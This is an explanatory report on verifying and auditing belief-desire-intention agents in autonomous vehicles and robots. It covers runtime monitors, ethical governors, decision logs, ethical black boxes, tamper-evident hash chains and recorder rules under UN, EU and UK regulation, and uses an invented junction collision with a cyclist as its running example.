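Another risk is that engineers write an assumption differently for the proof and the monitor. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) generate both versions from one specification, called a trace expression, which describes the sequences of events that may occur. They tried this on a version of the cruise control agent. With no assumptions about the driver, AJPF explored 4,906 states and took about half an hour to prove a property about braking. Assuming that the driver never presses both pedals at once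 and accelerates only when it is safe cut the search to 1,677 states and just over eight minutes.

Next they changed the agent so that it never overrides the driver. The property now depended on the assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. In a motorway simulation, they could make the car crash by accelerating at the wrong moment. The monitor reported the broken assumption as it happened but didn't prevent the crash, because it only raises an alarm. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) later added a more readable language for writing the assumptions.

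If an assumption is broken, the proof no longer covers what the machine is doing, which may or may not be dangerous. Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a human, switching to a failsafe system, or having the machine reason again about whether it is safe. Dennis, in a keynote paper also titled *Verifying autonomous systems*, adds the option of logging the violation for later analysis.

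A driverless car's right response to an alarm depends on where the car is. At the line it can stay put. In the middle of a junction, stopping may leave it in the path of other traffic, and a passenger could hardly take over in the four seconds before a cyclist arrives. Benjumea and colleagues give a similar warning about a robot that stops beside a hazard. Engineers should therefore make the alarm a percept, write plans for it, and include it in the search when they check the agent.

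### A second agent that checks the first

A governor is a separate component that vets the actions another program proposes. Its checks can be much simpler than the program it supervises, and engineers can verify them separately. This is especially useful when the supervised program is a neural network that nobody can verify.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built a governor that can propose actions as well as veto them, because a governor that only vetoes bad actions can't make the robot step in to help someone. The robot's controller suggests places to walk to. The governor simulates each walk and predicts how close it would bring the robot and a nearby human to danger. If every option leaves the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the human. A BDI program then picks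 the best option, and an "ethical black box" logs the decision.

They used the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws as the rules, which require a robot to protect humans, obey them, and protect itself, in that order of priority. They chose these laws for their simplicity and familiarity, and acknowledge their shortcomings.

The experiments used two small humanoid NAO robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One had the governor and the other stood in for a human. Object A counted as dangerous and object B as safe. Four cameras tracked everything 30 times a second, and the governor re-evaluated its choice about once a second.

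| Experiment | Governed robot's goal | "Human" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | A | Stood still | The robot went to B |
| Obedience | A, on the human's order | Stood still | The robot went to A |
| Saving the human | B | Walked towards A | The robot intercepted the human, then went to B |
| Saving and obeying | A, on the human's order | Walked towards A | The robot intercepted the human, then went to A |
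| Saving, with extra rules | B | Walked towards A | The robot intercepted the human closer to A, then went to B |

The extra rules made the robot prefer an interception point where it would wait longer, provided the human was still far from danger. This allowed for errors in its predictions. In the earlier rescues it had reached the human from the side, but now it stood in the human's path.

Bremner and colleagues report one trial of each experiment, which they describe as representative of several. The rescues worked partly because the "human" was programmed to stop when it came within half a metre of the other robot, but a real person might walk round it. The "human" also moved at only 2 centimetres per second. The governor makes one decision per second, so a cyclist at 5 metres per second would cover 5 metres between decisions.

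They also checked the governor's choices with AJPF. With two options to choose from, checking each of the three laws took under a minute. With three, they gave up after a week. They then added assumptions about the comparisons, for example that if the first option is better than the second and the second is better than the third, the first is better than the third. Checking each law then took between 64 and 77 hours and explored 1,708,076 states. They consider three options enough because the planner adds three, but in the rescue experiments the robot compared five: both objects and the three interception points. The proof also covers a model translated automatically from the governor's Python code, not the code itself.

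Others have built governors directly in BDI languages. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) proposed splitting the work between several "evidential reasoners" and an arbiter that uses their evidence to choose between options. *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues, 2022) implemented this design in Jason and added an agent that carries out the decision. The governor weighs good and bad consequences in one of the paper's two case studies and reasons about duties in the other.

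Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* describes an unmanned aircraft that ranks its ethical concerns and picks the plan whose worst violation is least serious. At an airport, it turns left and damages itself and airport equipment, rather than continue and risk hitting a crewed aircraft or turn right and risk hitting people. Another example is a smart home that won't evacuate people from a fire. Its rules score leaving the house as slightly bad and being safe as very good, but they also forbid it to intend anything bad, which presumably includes getting people to leave. A proof that a governor follows its rules wouldn't reveal this problem, so Dennis recommends separate checks on overriding safety concerns and legal constraints.

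Some BDI systems put such rules inside the main agent instead. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents* compares several, including one by Meneguzzi and colleagues that can decide which rules to break.

In the invented car, a governor could check each proposal to enter the junction and refuse those that broke the rules. This would catch a plan with a badly written guard, but not the missed cyclist if the governor relied on the same `way_clear` belief. The safety agent built by Benjumea and colleagues has this weakness because it shares a laser scanner and a computer with the navigation software. They want to separate the agent from the navigation software in a final version.

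### Which version was running

The car should keep a hash of each component and a record of when it was in use, so that engineers can show later that the car was running the program they had checked. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The components to cover are the plans, the interpreter, the abstraction engine, the perception model, the legal rules, the monitors and the control software. Engineers should also keep the files themselves, because they can't recreate an old perception model from its hash. Bremner and colleagues archived the versions of the agent library and model checker they had used because the library was still changing.

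Some updates require a new proof and others require new tests:

| Change | Proof about the agent | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Plans, their order or the interpreter | Repeat | Test the whole car again |
| A new percept | Repeat with a larger search | Test how accurately perception supplies it |
| An amended traffic rule | Check the new property | Translate the rule again first |
| A retrained perception model with the same percepts | Still holds | Repeat the tests of the assumption about perception |
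| A five-second gap cut to four | Still holds | Repeat those tests and ask lawyers whether four seconds is enough |
| A proof assumption that proved false | Repeat without it | Update the monitor |

Retraining the perception model is the easiest change to overlook. The proof remains valid, but `way_clear` may now be false in situations where it used to be true.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for such updates. Engineers link each safety claim to its evidence and to an estimate of what replacing that evidence would take. After an update, they sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide whether each doubtful claim needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review. Abeywickrama's team has so far implemented only the part used before release. Its software rewrites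 the safety argument automatically when results from the model checker PRISM change, but engineers still link results from the team's other checking tool by hand.

### Physical machines and simulations

The Scout Mini and NAO experiments ran on physical robots in laboratories, and Dennis and colleagues tested their satellite agent both on physical equipment and in simulation. *Toward Campus Mail Delivery Using BDI* (2020) describes an Australian military project that developed a BDI flight controller for the Codarra Avatar, a fixed-wing unmanned aircraft. It also describes later work by Menegol that used BDI to control a drone. Ferrando and colleagues report that agents similar to their cruise control have been connected to physical vehicles.

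Their own cruise control and the driverless taxi ran only in simulation. RAIN Hub, a British research programme on robots for the nuclear industry, lists several robots that researchers have controlled through ROS-A, including the Mars rover Curiosity, but all were 3D simulations. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) present a design for an inspection robot they had not yet built. None of these accounts describes a BDI agent controlling a car in public traffic.

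## Recording decisions and the reasons for them

After a collision, engineers can't rely on rerunning an autonomous car's program to find out why it entered a junction. In *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017) point out that programs reacting to events in real time seldom behave the same way twice. They add that when an agent fails to select the right action, the cause usually lies in a much earlier state. The car therefore has to record its reasons as it drives, starting well before anything goes wrong.

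### The fields of a decision record

A useful decision record has ten fields. The examples below come from the moment when the invented car enters the junction.

| Field | Example | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:05:12.2, cycle 4 | How the decision fits with events elsewhere in the car |
| Percepts and their source | `way_clear`, from the camera image taken at 12.0 | Whether to look for a fault in perception or in the plans |
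| Belief changes | None in this cycle | What the agent believed at any moment, by adding up the changes |
| Active goals | `across` | What the agent was trying to achieve |
| Applicable plans | Plan 4 only | Whether the agent had a choice |
| Guard values | `at_line`, `looked` and `way_clear` all held | Why each plan did or didn't apply |
| Plan chosen | Plan 4, newly chosen | Whether this was a new decision or a step in an older one |
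| Action | `enter` | Which command the agent sent |
| Outcome | Position sensor reported `in_junction` at 14.0 | Whether the car carried out the command |
| Software version | Hashes of the plans, perception model and other components | Which program to read |

The outcome should come from a sensor, because an agent may, like Benjumea and colleagues' robot, believe it has stopped without checking.

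A list of actions can't replace the field for belief changes. As Koeman and colleagues explain, adding a belief the agent already holds changes nothing, and GOAL deletes an achieved goal without any instruction in the program. They conclude that the recorder has to be part of the interpreter. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025) built automatic logging for Jason in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*. They also prefer it because it always captures the same information and needs no extra work from programmers. Programmers who choose what to log will probably choose the failures they expect.

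### Options the agent rejected

The record should also include the plans that the agent passed over and the values of the guard conditions that ruled them out. An agent that considers its options in a fixed order selects one only if that option's condition is true and the conditions of all earlier options are false (*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, 2026). So when the driverless taxi uses its plan for icy roads, part of the reason is that its earlier plan, for unavoidable obstacles, did not apply, and a record of the chosen plan alone would omit this.

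If the record contains only `enter`, an investigator can't tell from it why the invented car didn't wait. The programmers may never have written a plan for waiting. If they did, its guard may have been false, or its guard may have been true but another plan came first. The investigator would look for a different mistake in each case.

For the junction program, investigators can work out the guard values later from the stored beliefs and the program file. But they couldn't reconstruct a choice that GOAL made between several applicable actions, or one that depended on a learned model the manufacturer has since replaced. Guard values also take up very little space, and investigators can use them to check the evidence. If the stored values differ from the recalculated ones, either the record is damaged or somebody has supplied the wrong program.

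A record can only include options that someone programmed. The junction program has no plan for swerving, so its log will never show that the car considered swerving and rejected it.

### The invented car's log

The log below covers the invented collision. Every entry also contains the goal `across`, the software hashes and a sequence number. Times are in seconds after 14:05.

| Entry | Time | What arrived or changed | Plans and guards | Step and outcome |
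|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 06.0 | Position sensor: `approaching` | Plan 1 chosen. Plans 2 to 6 rejected: no belief `at_line` or `in_junction` | `stop_at_line`. Wheels stopped at 08.9 |
| 2 | 09.0 | `at_line` replaces `approaching` | Plan 2 chosen: `at_line` held, `looked` absent. Plans 3 and 4 rejected: `looked` absent | `look_around`. Finished at 11.9 |
| 3 | 12.0 | Camera: possible cyclist, 22 metres away, 5 metres per second, confidence 0.41 | None. The abstraction engine discards detections below 0.60 | Engine sends `way_clear` |
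| 4 | 12.1 | Agent adds `way_clear` | Plan 2 continues | Agent adds `looked` |
| 5 | 12.2 | No change | Plan 4 chosen: `at_line`, `looked` and `way_clear` held. Plan 2 rejected: `looked` held. Plan 3 rejected: `way_clear` held | `enter`. Car in junction at 14.0 |
| 6 | 14.1 | `in_junction` replaces `at_line`. Agent loses `way_clear` | Plan 4 continues | Agent deletes `looked` |
| 7 | 14.2 | No change | Plan 5 chosen: `in_junction` held, `hazard` absent. Plan 6 rejected: `hazard` absent | `drive_on`. Unfinished at 16.4 |
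| 8 | 16.4 | Impact sensor: contact | None. Control software stops the car without the agent | Wheels stopped at 17.1 |

Entry 3 comes from the abstraction engine, so a log of only the agent's decisions would omit it. Investigators would see that the agent believed `way_clear` but not that the camera had detected something 4.4 seconds from the junction.

The car should also log the time of the latest camera image, so that investigators can tell whether `hazard` was absent in entry 7 because the camera detected no hazard or because the camera had stopped working.

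### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka of Oxford University proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) recommends that the box store the internal states of a robot's ethical governor from the moments before an accident, and calls for a single mandatory standard for driverless cars. According to the paper, such a record should show "exactly why" the robot made an incorrect decision, but this is too optimistic if the governor reasoned correctly from a false belief.

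Winfield describes an early version for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot, in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021). The box stores the state of two motors, eight infrared sensors and the battery, along with a code for what the robot is doing. For example, the code for "turn left" might be stored with an angle of 40 degrees and the reason "avoid obstacle right". Data flows only from the robot's controller to the box, because the box must not interfere with the robot.

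After further tests on another robot, MiRo, the team published a draft open standard for social robots, which work close to people. In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) invited comments on version 0.1. The draft has three types of record. One identifies the robot, one describes the stored data, and one contains sensor readings, motor positions and decisions. Each record ends with a checksum, a short code that reveals accidental damage.

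By default, the box saves movements and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds and camera images every 10 seconds. That may be enough for a slow household robot, but a cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second covers 10 metres between sensor readings.

The draft also does not require reasons. Its decision field holds a code and an optional explanation, so a manufacturer could comply by logging only the code for "enter". A car's agent would need the additional fields for beliefs, guards and rejected plans.

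### The draft standard since 2022

Winfield called the draft incomplete because it covers only the data and its format, and promised further versions. The team later presented it to experts and policy makers at a parliamentary roundtable, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the Ethical Black Box for robots*. But *Publications and useful links*, a list from the team's project that runs to 2025, includes no later draft, so the standard appears to have stopped at version 0.1.

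The project, RoboTIPS, went on to test black boxes in mock accident investigations. In 2022 volunteers acted out an accident with a care robot, and investigators correctly identified the robot's role in it. In 2023 investigators examined a toy dog that had misbehaved because of a virus, and they correctly identified the cause.

The third exercise was the most informative about recorders. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse worker, played by a volunteer, who wears a powered upper-body exoskeleton. He scuffles with a colleague and later has an accident while lifting a box. The recorder saved 12 values once a second, but a fault that day stopped it from recording the muscle sensor readings. The remaining data showed no arm movement during the scuffle. This suggested that the worker might not have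 pushed his colleague, but the investigators couldn't be confident without the muscle readings.

At the time of the second accident, every recorded value fell to zero. The investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power, but the discussion afterwards showed that a broken recorder could have produced the same zeros. Winfield and colleagues therefore recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. The investigators also found the sensor data hard to understand, and they warned that a log can be persuasive even when it covers only part of what happened.

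These exercises show that investigators can use such a log, but they are weak evidence of how much it helps. The organisers had planned the accidents, and RoboTIPS describes no comparison with investigators who relied only on witnesses.

### One component that decides and explains

A separate recorder can miss information that nobody thought to send it. In a paper dated October 2022 and posted in 2026, Luckcuck and colleagues propose avoiding this by routing all of a robot's information through a "Central Executive", which consists of a BDI agent and an Explainer. The Explainer stores the raw sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from it, the plan the agent chose, and the reasons for that choice.

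In one example, a rover in a nuclear waste store is heading to waypoint B when it detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. The Explainer already has the sensor reading, the belief and the change of plan, so it can give the operator a reason and even a picture of the obstacle.

Because sending everything through one component could slow the robot down, Luckcuck and colleagues let other components communicate directly, provided the Central Executive receives the same information at the same time. If that copy were lost, the car could react to something that never appeared in its log. If the Central Executive crashed, both the decisions and the recording could stop when investigators most need a record.

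The Explainer can also start the agent's reasoning to test a hypothetical instruction, which breaks the black box's rule that data flows only one way. A safer design for a car would give the agent all the information, as Luckcuck and colleagues suggest, but copy it over a one-way link to a recorder with its own power supply. Engineers could then test hypothetical instructions on a copy of the agent.

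### A common vocabulary for records

Investigators may need to compare records from several manufacturers, but current systems don't share a format. Yan (2025), in *Engineering Inter-Agent Explainability in BDI Agents*, finds that some explanation systems for BDI agents store their material as trees and others as logs.

Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) offer a possible shared format in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines types of things and the relations between them. Theirs has 22 types, including beliefs, intentions, plans and justifications, and 71 relations. They designed it to answer 18 questions, such as what triggered a mental process and which beliefs, desires and intentions were valid at a given time.

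In the invented log, the belief `way_clear` would be valid from 12.1 to 14.1, with the camera image as its justification. An investigator could then search any manufacturer's log for the car's beliefs at 12.2 and get the results in the same form.

The ontology would need some additions first, because none of the 18 questions covers rejected plans or software versions. Its tests are also weak evidence of how well it would work for accident records. Zuppiroli and colleagues gave GPT-4o nine reasoning tests about everyday tasks. With the ontology, GPT-4o found inconsistencies in two tests that it had missed without the ontology. One of these was buying water filters while at work, which is not a contradiction because people can order them on a phone.

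### How much to store

Suppose the car writes a 200-byte record ten times a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so it needs:

200 × 10 × 86,400 = 172,800,000 bytes, or about 173 megabytes a day

A year of nonstop driving would take up about 63 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card. Camera images need far more space.

Logging only decisions takes much less storage. The invented agent chose a plan four times at the junction. At that rate, if the car crosses 500 junctions a day and each decision takes 1,000 bytes, including guards and rejected plans, the log grows by 2 megabytes a day. But it would contain nothing between 14.2 and 16.4, while the cyclist was approaching, and would omit the discarded detection.

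A sensible compromise is to store every decision, belief change and discarded detection, but keep detailed sensor data only for the last few minutes. A 20-byte heartbeat every second would add just 1.7 megabytes a day.

The recorder's effect on the agent's speed is a more serious problem than its use of storage. Koeman and colleagues measured this effect with four GOAL agents controlling characters in a fast video game, averaging the results over ten one-minute runs.

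| What they recorded | Reasoning cycles per minute, all four agents | Storage per agent per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | None |
| Incoming events | 3,266 | 2 MB |
| Events and changes to beliefs and goals | 2,974 | 4 MB |
| The same, with locations in the program code | 2,937 | About 5 MB |
| The agent's full state | 316 | About 390 MB |

Recording only incoming events had no significant effect on speed. But investigators would have to rerun the agent to find out what it believed, which works only if the agent always makes the same choice from the same input. Recording changes to the agents' state as well removed the need to rerun them, but reduced the agents' cycles by about a tenth. Recording full copies of their state reduced the cycles by about nine-tenths.

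Koeman and colleagues found that turning on their recorder did not change which tests passed. A 10% slowdown could still matter to a car that has to brake, so engineers should run their timing tests with the recorder on. They can reduce the delay by having the agent put each record in a memory queue for a separate processor to save. If the queue fills up, the agent should keep driving and the recorder should note how many records it lost.

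### Clocks and overwritten data

The camera and the agent may run on different computers whose clocks disagree. If the camera's clock is 0.3 seconds slow, a detection stamped 12.0 really happened at 12.3, just after the agent decided to enter. In the log, the car would appear to have detected the cyclist before the decision.

Engineers should synchronise the clocks regularly and record any difference between them. For each percept, they should also record when the sensor took the reading and when the agent received it. Sequence numbers preserve the order of records when a timestamp is wrong. In a sample log in the draft black-box standard, for example, the thirteenth record has a time 11 seconds before the twelfth, probably because of a copying error.

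Many recorders overwrite their oldest data when they run out of space. At 173 megabytes a day, a 1-gigabyte memory fills in less than six days, so the record of a near miss would be gone if someone complained two weeks later. The car should lock the relevant part of the log after an impact, hard braking or an alarm from a monitor, and copy it to storage elsewhere. A collision with a cyclist may be too light to trigger a sensor designed for crashes between cars, so the car shouldn't depend on that sensor alone.

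### Logs that someone could edit

A manufacturer facing a claim has a motive to change the log. The checksum in the draft standard wouldn't prevent this, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum.

A hash chain makes edits to the log harder to hide because each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes the confidence in entry 3 from 0.41 to 0.11, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hashes in every later entry. A manufacturer that holds the whole log could do this in moments, so the car also has to regularly send its latest hash to an outsider, such as an insurer or regulator.

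In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) use a more elaborate version for groups of machines. They argue that ordinary debugging logs don't establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries appeared or whether any are missing. In their system, each machine signs its messages with a secret key and lists the earlier messages it acted on. The recorder regularly hashes the latest messages in pairs, repeating the process until one hash, called a Merkle root, remains. It signs this root and links it to the previous block of messages. The manufacturer, operator, insurer and regulator all hold copies. If someone deletes a message that another message refers to, the system flags the gap and treats it as uncertainty about who was responsible.

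This protection depends on nobody stealing the keys. It also covers only messages sent through the recorded channel, so an instruction sent another way would leave no trace. A message with a valid signature can still be false. The hypothetical car could sign its false belief that the way was clear, and a dishonest manufacturer that controlled the agent and its key could sign a false entry from the start.

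Someone who controls the recorder could also alter records before their hash leaves the car. If the car sends a hash every minute, they could rewrite most of the minute before a collision. Sending a 32-byte hash every second would limit the rewrite to one second and use less than 3 megabytes a day.

### Recordings of people

A detailed log will contain information about people who never agreed to be recorded. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, expected the black box of a home-care robot to hold video, voice recordings and data on the user's position and condition. A car's log could show where its passengers went and the faces of people on the pavement. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) warns that ethical and legal concerns may lead people to resist such recording.

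The law determines who may read these records and those of the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), the recorder that vehicle regulations require. Engineers can still limit what the car collects. Most entries need only a distance, a speed and a confidence figure, and the car can delete its images after a few minutes unless there has been an incident.

Deleting an entry breaks a hash chain, so deletion can conflict with tamper protection. The car can avoid this by storing images in a separate encrypted file and putting only the file's hash in the chain. The manufacturer can then delete the images without breaking the chain, and investigators can still check any images that remain.

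## What the law requires to be recorded and who may read it

The hypothetical car's log contained its beliefs, the plans it rejected and a detection that its software discarded. Vehicle regulations would have required the manufacturer to keep very little of this. They require recorders mainly so that investigators can tell who or what was driving and how the vehicle moved.

### The UN rules of June 2026

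On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls it the first international regulation for such systems. It comes in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's approvals of new vehicle types. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 also covers countries outside that arrangement, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both contain rules for the DSSAD, the recorder for automated driving.

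Neither version by itself bound any manufacturer in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. Individual countries can still opt out. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier date, reporting in June that the rules would probably take effect in about a month.

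The GTR has no such date. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country starts its own process for adopting all or part of a GTR, and can decline if it explains why in writing. In October 2026 NHTSA was still collecting comments on an update to its voluntary guidance and planned to continue until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. China seems to have moved faster. In a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative describes a national regulation based on the draft GTR, with more detailed provisions added.

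### Events, and the seconds around a collision

A DSSAD keeps a running list of time-stamped events. When something such as a collision triggers it, it also saves a detailed series of measurements from before and after.

GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists the main events that a self-driving car's data recorder (DSSAD) must log: when someone or something turns a self-driving feature on or off, when the car leaves the conditions the feature was designed for, and when the system falls back on a safe response because it can't carry on. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), which advised Britain's Department for Transport on what a DSSAD should store, also lists emergency manoeuvres, requests for a human to take over, detected collisions and severe system failures.

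Most of these events help to establish who was in control, which matters after a crash like the one in Katy, Texas, where the driver said the software was driving. But neither list includes entering a junction. For the invented collision, the recorded events might show only that the system was on, detected a collision and then stopped the car.

The measurements around the trigger, which include the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors, are more useful. In April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the group drafting the DSSAD rules agreed to also require images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. These figures come from corrections to the drafts. The version that governments voted on in June contained further changes to the recording specifications, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

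The invented car's impact sensor registered contact at 16.4 seconds, so a rule requiring images from 7 seconds before and after impact would preserve those from 9.4 to 23.4 seconds. That period includes the camera image of the cyclist at 12.0 and the decision to enter the junction at 12.2. An investigator could see the cyclist and then see the car pull out. The images wouldn't show that the car's software had detected her and discarded the detection, or that the agent then held the belief `way_clear`. If the car had stalled in the junction for ten seconds before the impact, the decision to enter would have fallen outside the preserved period.

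Whether the discarded detection is recorded could depend on the definition of "detected objects". The drafting group approved definitions for these objects and how to record them in February 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs notes. The record should include the cyclist if a detected object is anything the sensors pick up, but if it is only what the software accepts as real, a manufacturer could comply fully and store nothing about her. An investigator should find out which interpretation the manufacturer used before concluding from an empty list that the car detected nothing.

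The DSSAD is still a clear improvement on the event data recorder (EDR), the older crash recorder in ordinary cars. Chen and Hynd explain that an EDR typically saves data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so hitting a cyclist may leave no record. They designed their list of data to cover such collisions.

Near misses are a bigger gap. The drafting group postponed them to a second phase, and in March 2026 its members were still asking what counts as a near miss and how recording one would improve safety. This is unfortunate, because a near miss can reveal the same false belief as a collision without anyone getting hurt. Britain has also raised questions about what a car must record after it has brought itself to a safe stop.

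### The argument about cost

Parts suppliers welcomed the regulation but objected to the amount of data. *Shaping the standard*, by the European suppliers' association CLEPA, warns that requiring "excessive or non-essential data retention" would raise the cost of cloud storage, complicate vehicle design and slow down compliance. It doesn't give a figure or specify which data would be excessive.

The industry made a similar complaint about EDRs, opposing an increase from two measurements a second to ten because it would be burdensome to implement. In March 2026 regulators replied that investigators needed the extra detail to reconstruct accidents, and the group adopted the higher rate. A cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second moves 2.5 metres between measurements at the lower rate and half a metre at the higher one, which could easily decide whether a reconstruction places her in front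 of the car or beside it.

Chen and Hynd tried to deal with the cost in advance by asking collision investigators which data they needed and which would be nice to have, then writing specifications only for the priority items.

The cost depends far more on how often the recorder triggers than on what it saves each time. Suppose a car has eight cameras, each saving ten half-megabyte images a second. The 14 seconds around a collision would take up:

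14 × 10 × 8 × 0.5 = 560 megabytes

That takes little storage for a collision. But if the trigger also fired at every hard stop, say five times a day, the car would accumulate about 500 gigabytes in six months. The industry's objection to the triggers for lorries and buses is therefore more convincing than its general objection. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), carmakers and suppliers argue that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for data that has to be stored for several months, and that a vehicle's last stop is an unreliable sign of a crash. They propose relying on detected collisions, along with either the airbag system or a new independent trigger.

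The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most American carmakers, supports the GTR but warns that DSSAD data, incident reports and safety documents would together form an extensive body of evidence. US courts give each side broad rights to demand documents from the other. The Alliance wants rules to stop claimants from using a company's internal safety analyses as admissions.

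This argument has some merit for the analyses, since engineers may write less frankly about a weakness if a lawyer will later read their words to a jury. It is a poor argument for restricting DSSAD data, which is a record of events rather than opinions. With no human driver, the driving system "could be the only witness" to a collision, according to SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a voluntary standard for such recorders.

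### Who may read the recorder

The UN guidance covers how to read DSSAD data in more detail than who may read it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* requires the data to be retrievable through an electronic interface that follows a public standard, whether the data is stored in the car or on a remote server, so investigators should not have to depend on the manufacturer's software. If the car has manual controls, its display must also show when the self-driving feature was turned on and off, though data protection rules may restrict access to the exact times.

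National law, not any of these rules, determines whether the injured cyclist is entitled to the data, and it varies by country. Germany's Road Traffic Act has an unusually clear rule for cars that can drive themselves but still have a driver: after an accident, the car's keeper must arrange for other people to get the recorded data if they need it to bring or defend a claim. In the United States, the cyclist would normally have to sue before demanding the data from the manufacturer.

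Under European data protection law, she can also ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about her. That should cover images in which she can be identified. It is much less certain to cover the agent's plans or a threshold in its code, which are not about her.

Public authorities' access to data is also disputed. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants any federal rules to leave states and cities free to collect operating data from driverless cars in their area. It also wants companies to state in their reports to regulators whether the car was outside its intended conditions, whether a system failed and whether a remote worker was involved. In its January 2026 survey, 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators. The Alliance opposes duplicate reporting and asks NHTSA to use its existing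 system, under which companies already report certain crashes.

### EU and British rules for automated vehicles

The EU had its own rules before the UN did. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. It is in force, and its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. As adopted in 2022, it requires the driving system to record certain occurrences while it is active, including activation, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, failures, and messages to and from a remote operator.

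The last item would have helped in the Austin school bus case. The rule would require a car to record that it had asked a remote worker for help and received an answer, but not how its software used the answer.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government make companies collect and share information as a condition of putting self-driving vehicles on the road, but the Act does not itself list the data. A company commits an offence if it gives the authorities false information about safety or withholds information they have required.

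The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles. Like air accident investigators, their job is to find causes and ways to prevent a repetition, not to assign blame. They can enter premises, examine and seize evidence, and require people to hand over information and answer questions. But if the invented car's manufacturer never stored the agent's beliefs, an inspector would have to reconstruct them from the program and whatever sensor data remained.

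How useful the Act is to investigators will therefore depend on the regulations made under it. Chen and Hynd wrote in May 2025 that these were not yet final, and that Britain would need a clear, tested specification of the data before the vehicles arrived. The government was then aiming to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

### Logs and explanations under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains broader duties to keep logs, but they mostly don't apply to cars. The Act classifies AI safety components in vehicles as high-risk but exempts them from most of the high-risk rules because vehicles have their own approval system. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so the logging duty could apply to cars indirectly.

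High-risk systems that the Act covers fully, such as those for sorting job applications, must be able to record events automatically throughout their working lives. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can ask the supplier for access. The Act lists what a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features.

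The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask for the main elements of the decision and the part the system played in it. The right applies to most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, but not to systems that manage road traffic or other critical infrastructure. The cyclist couldn't use it against the car's manufacturer. Even where the right applies, the organisation could write its explanation months later, and the Act doesn't require a stored record of the system's reasons to check it against.

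Under the original Act, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements until as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The logging duties for listed uses would apply in December 2026 under the original dates but not under the proposed ones. A company should therefore use the deadline in the current consolidated Act, not the 2024 text. The invented car's position is the same under both timetables.

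### A voluntary standard that asks for reasons

IEEE 7001 is a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE. Alan Winfield, who proposed the ethical black box, led the group that wrote it. Because different people need different information, the standard sets separate transparency scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. Each scale runs from level 0 (no transparency) to level 5.

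The lower levels require only that accident investigators have basic means of finding out what the system did. Higher levels require a proper data recorder, and near the top, the record must include the system's high-level decisions and the reasons for them. A BDI agent could meet that last requirement by storing its beliefs, goals and plans, but a car that stored only images and speeds would not meet it.

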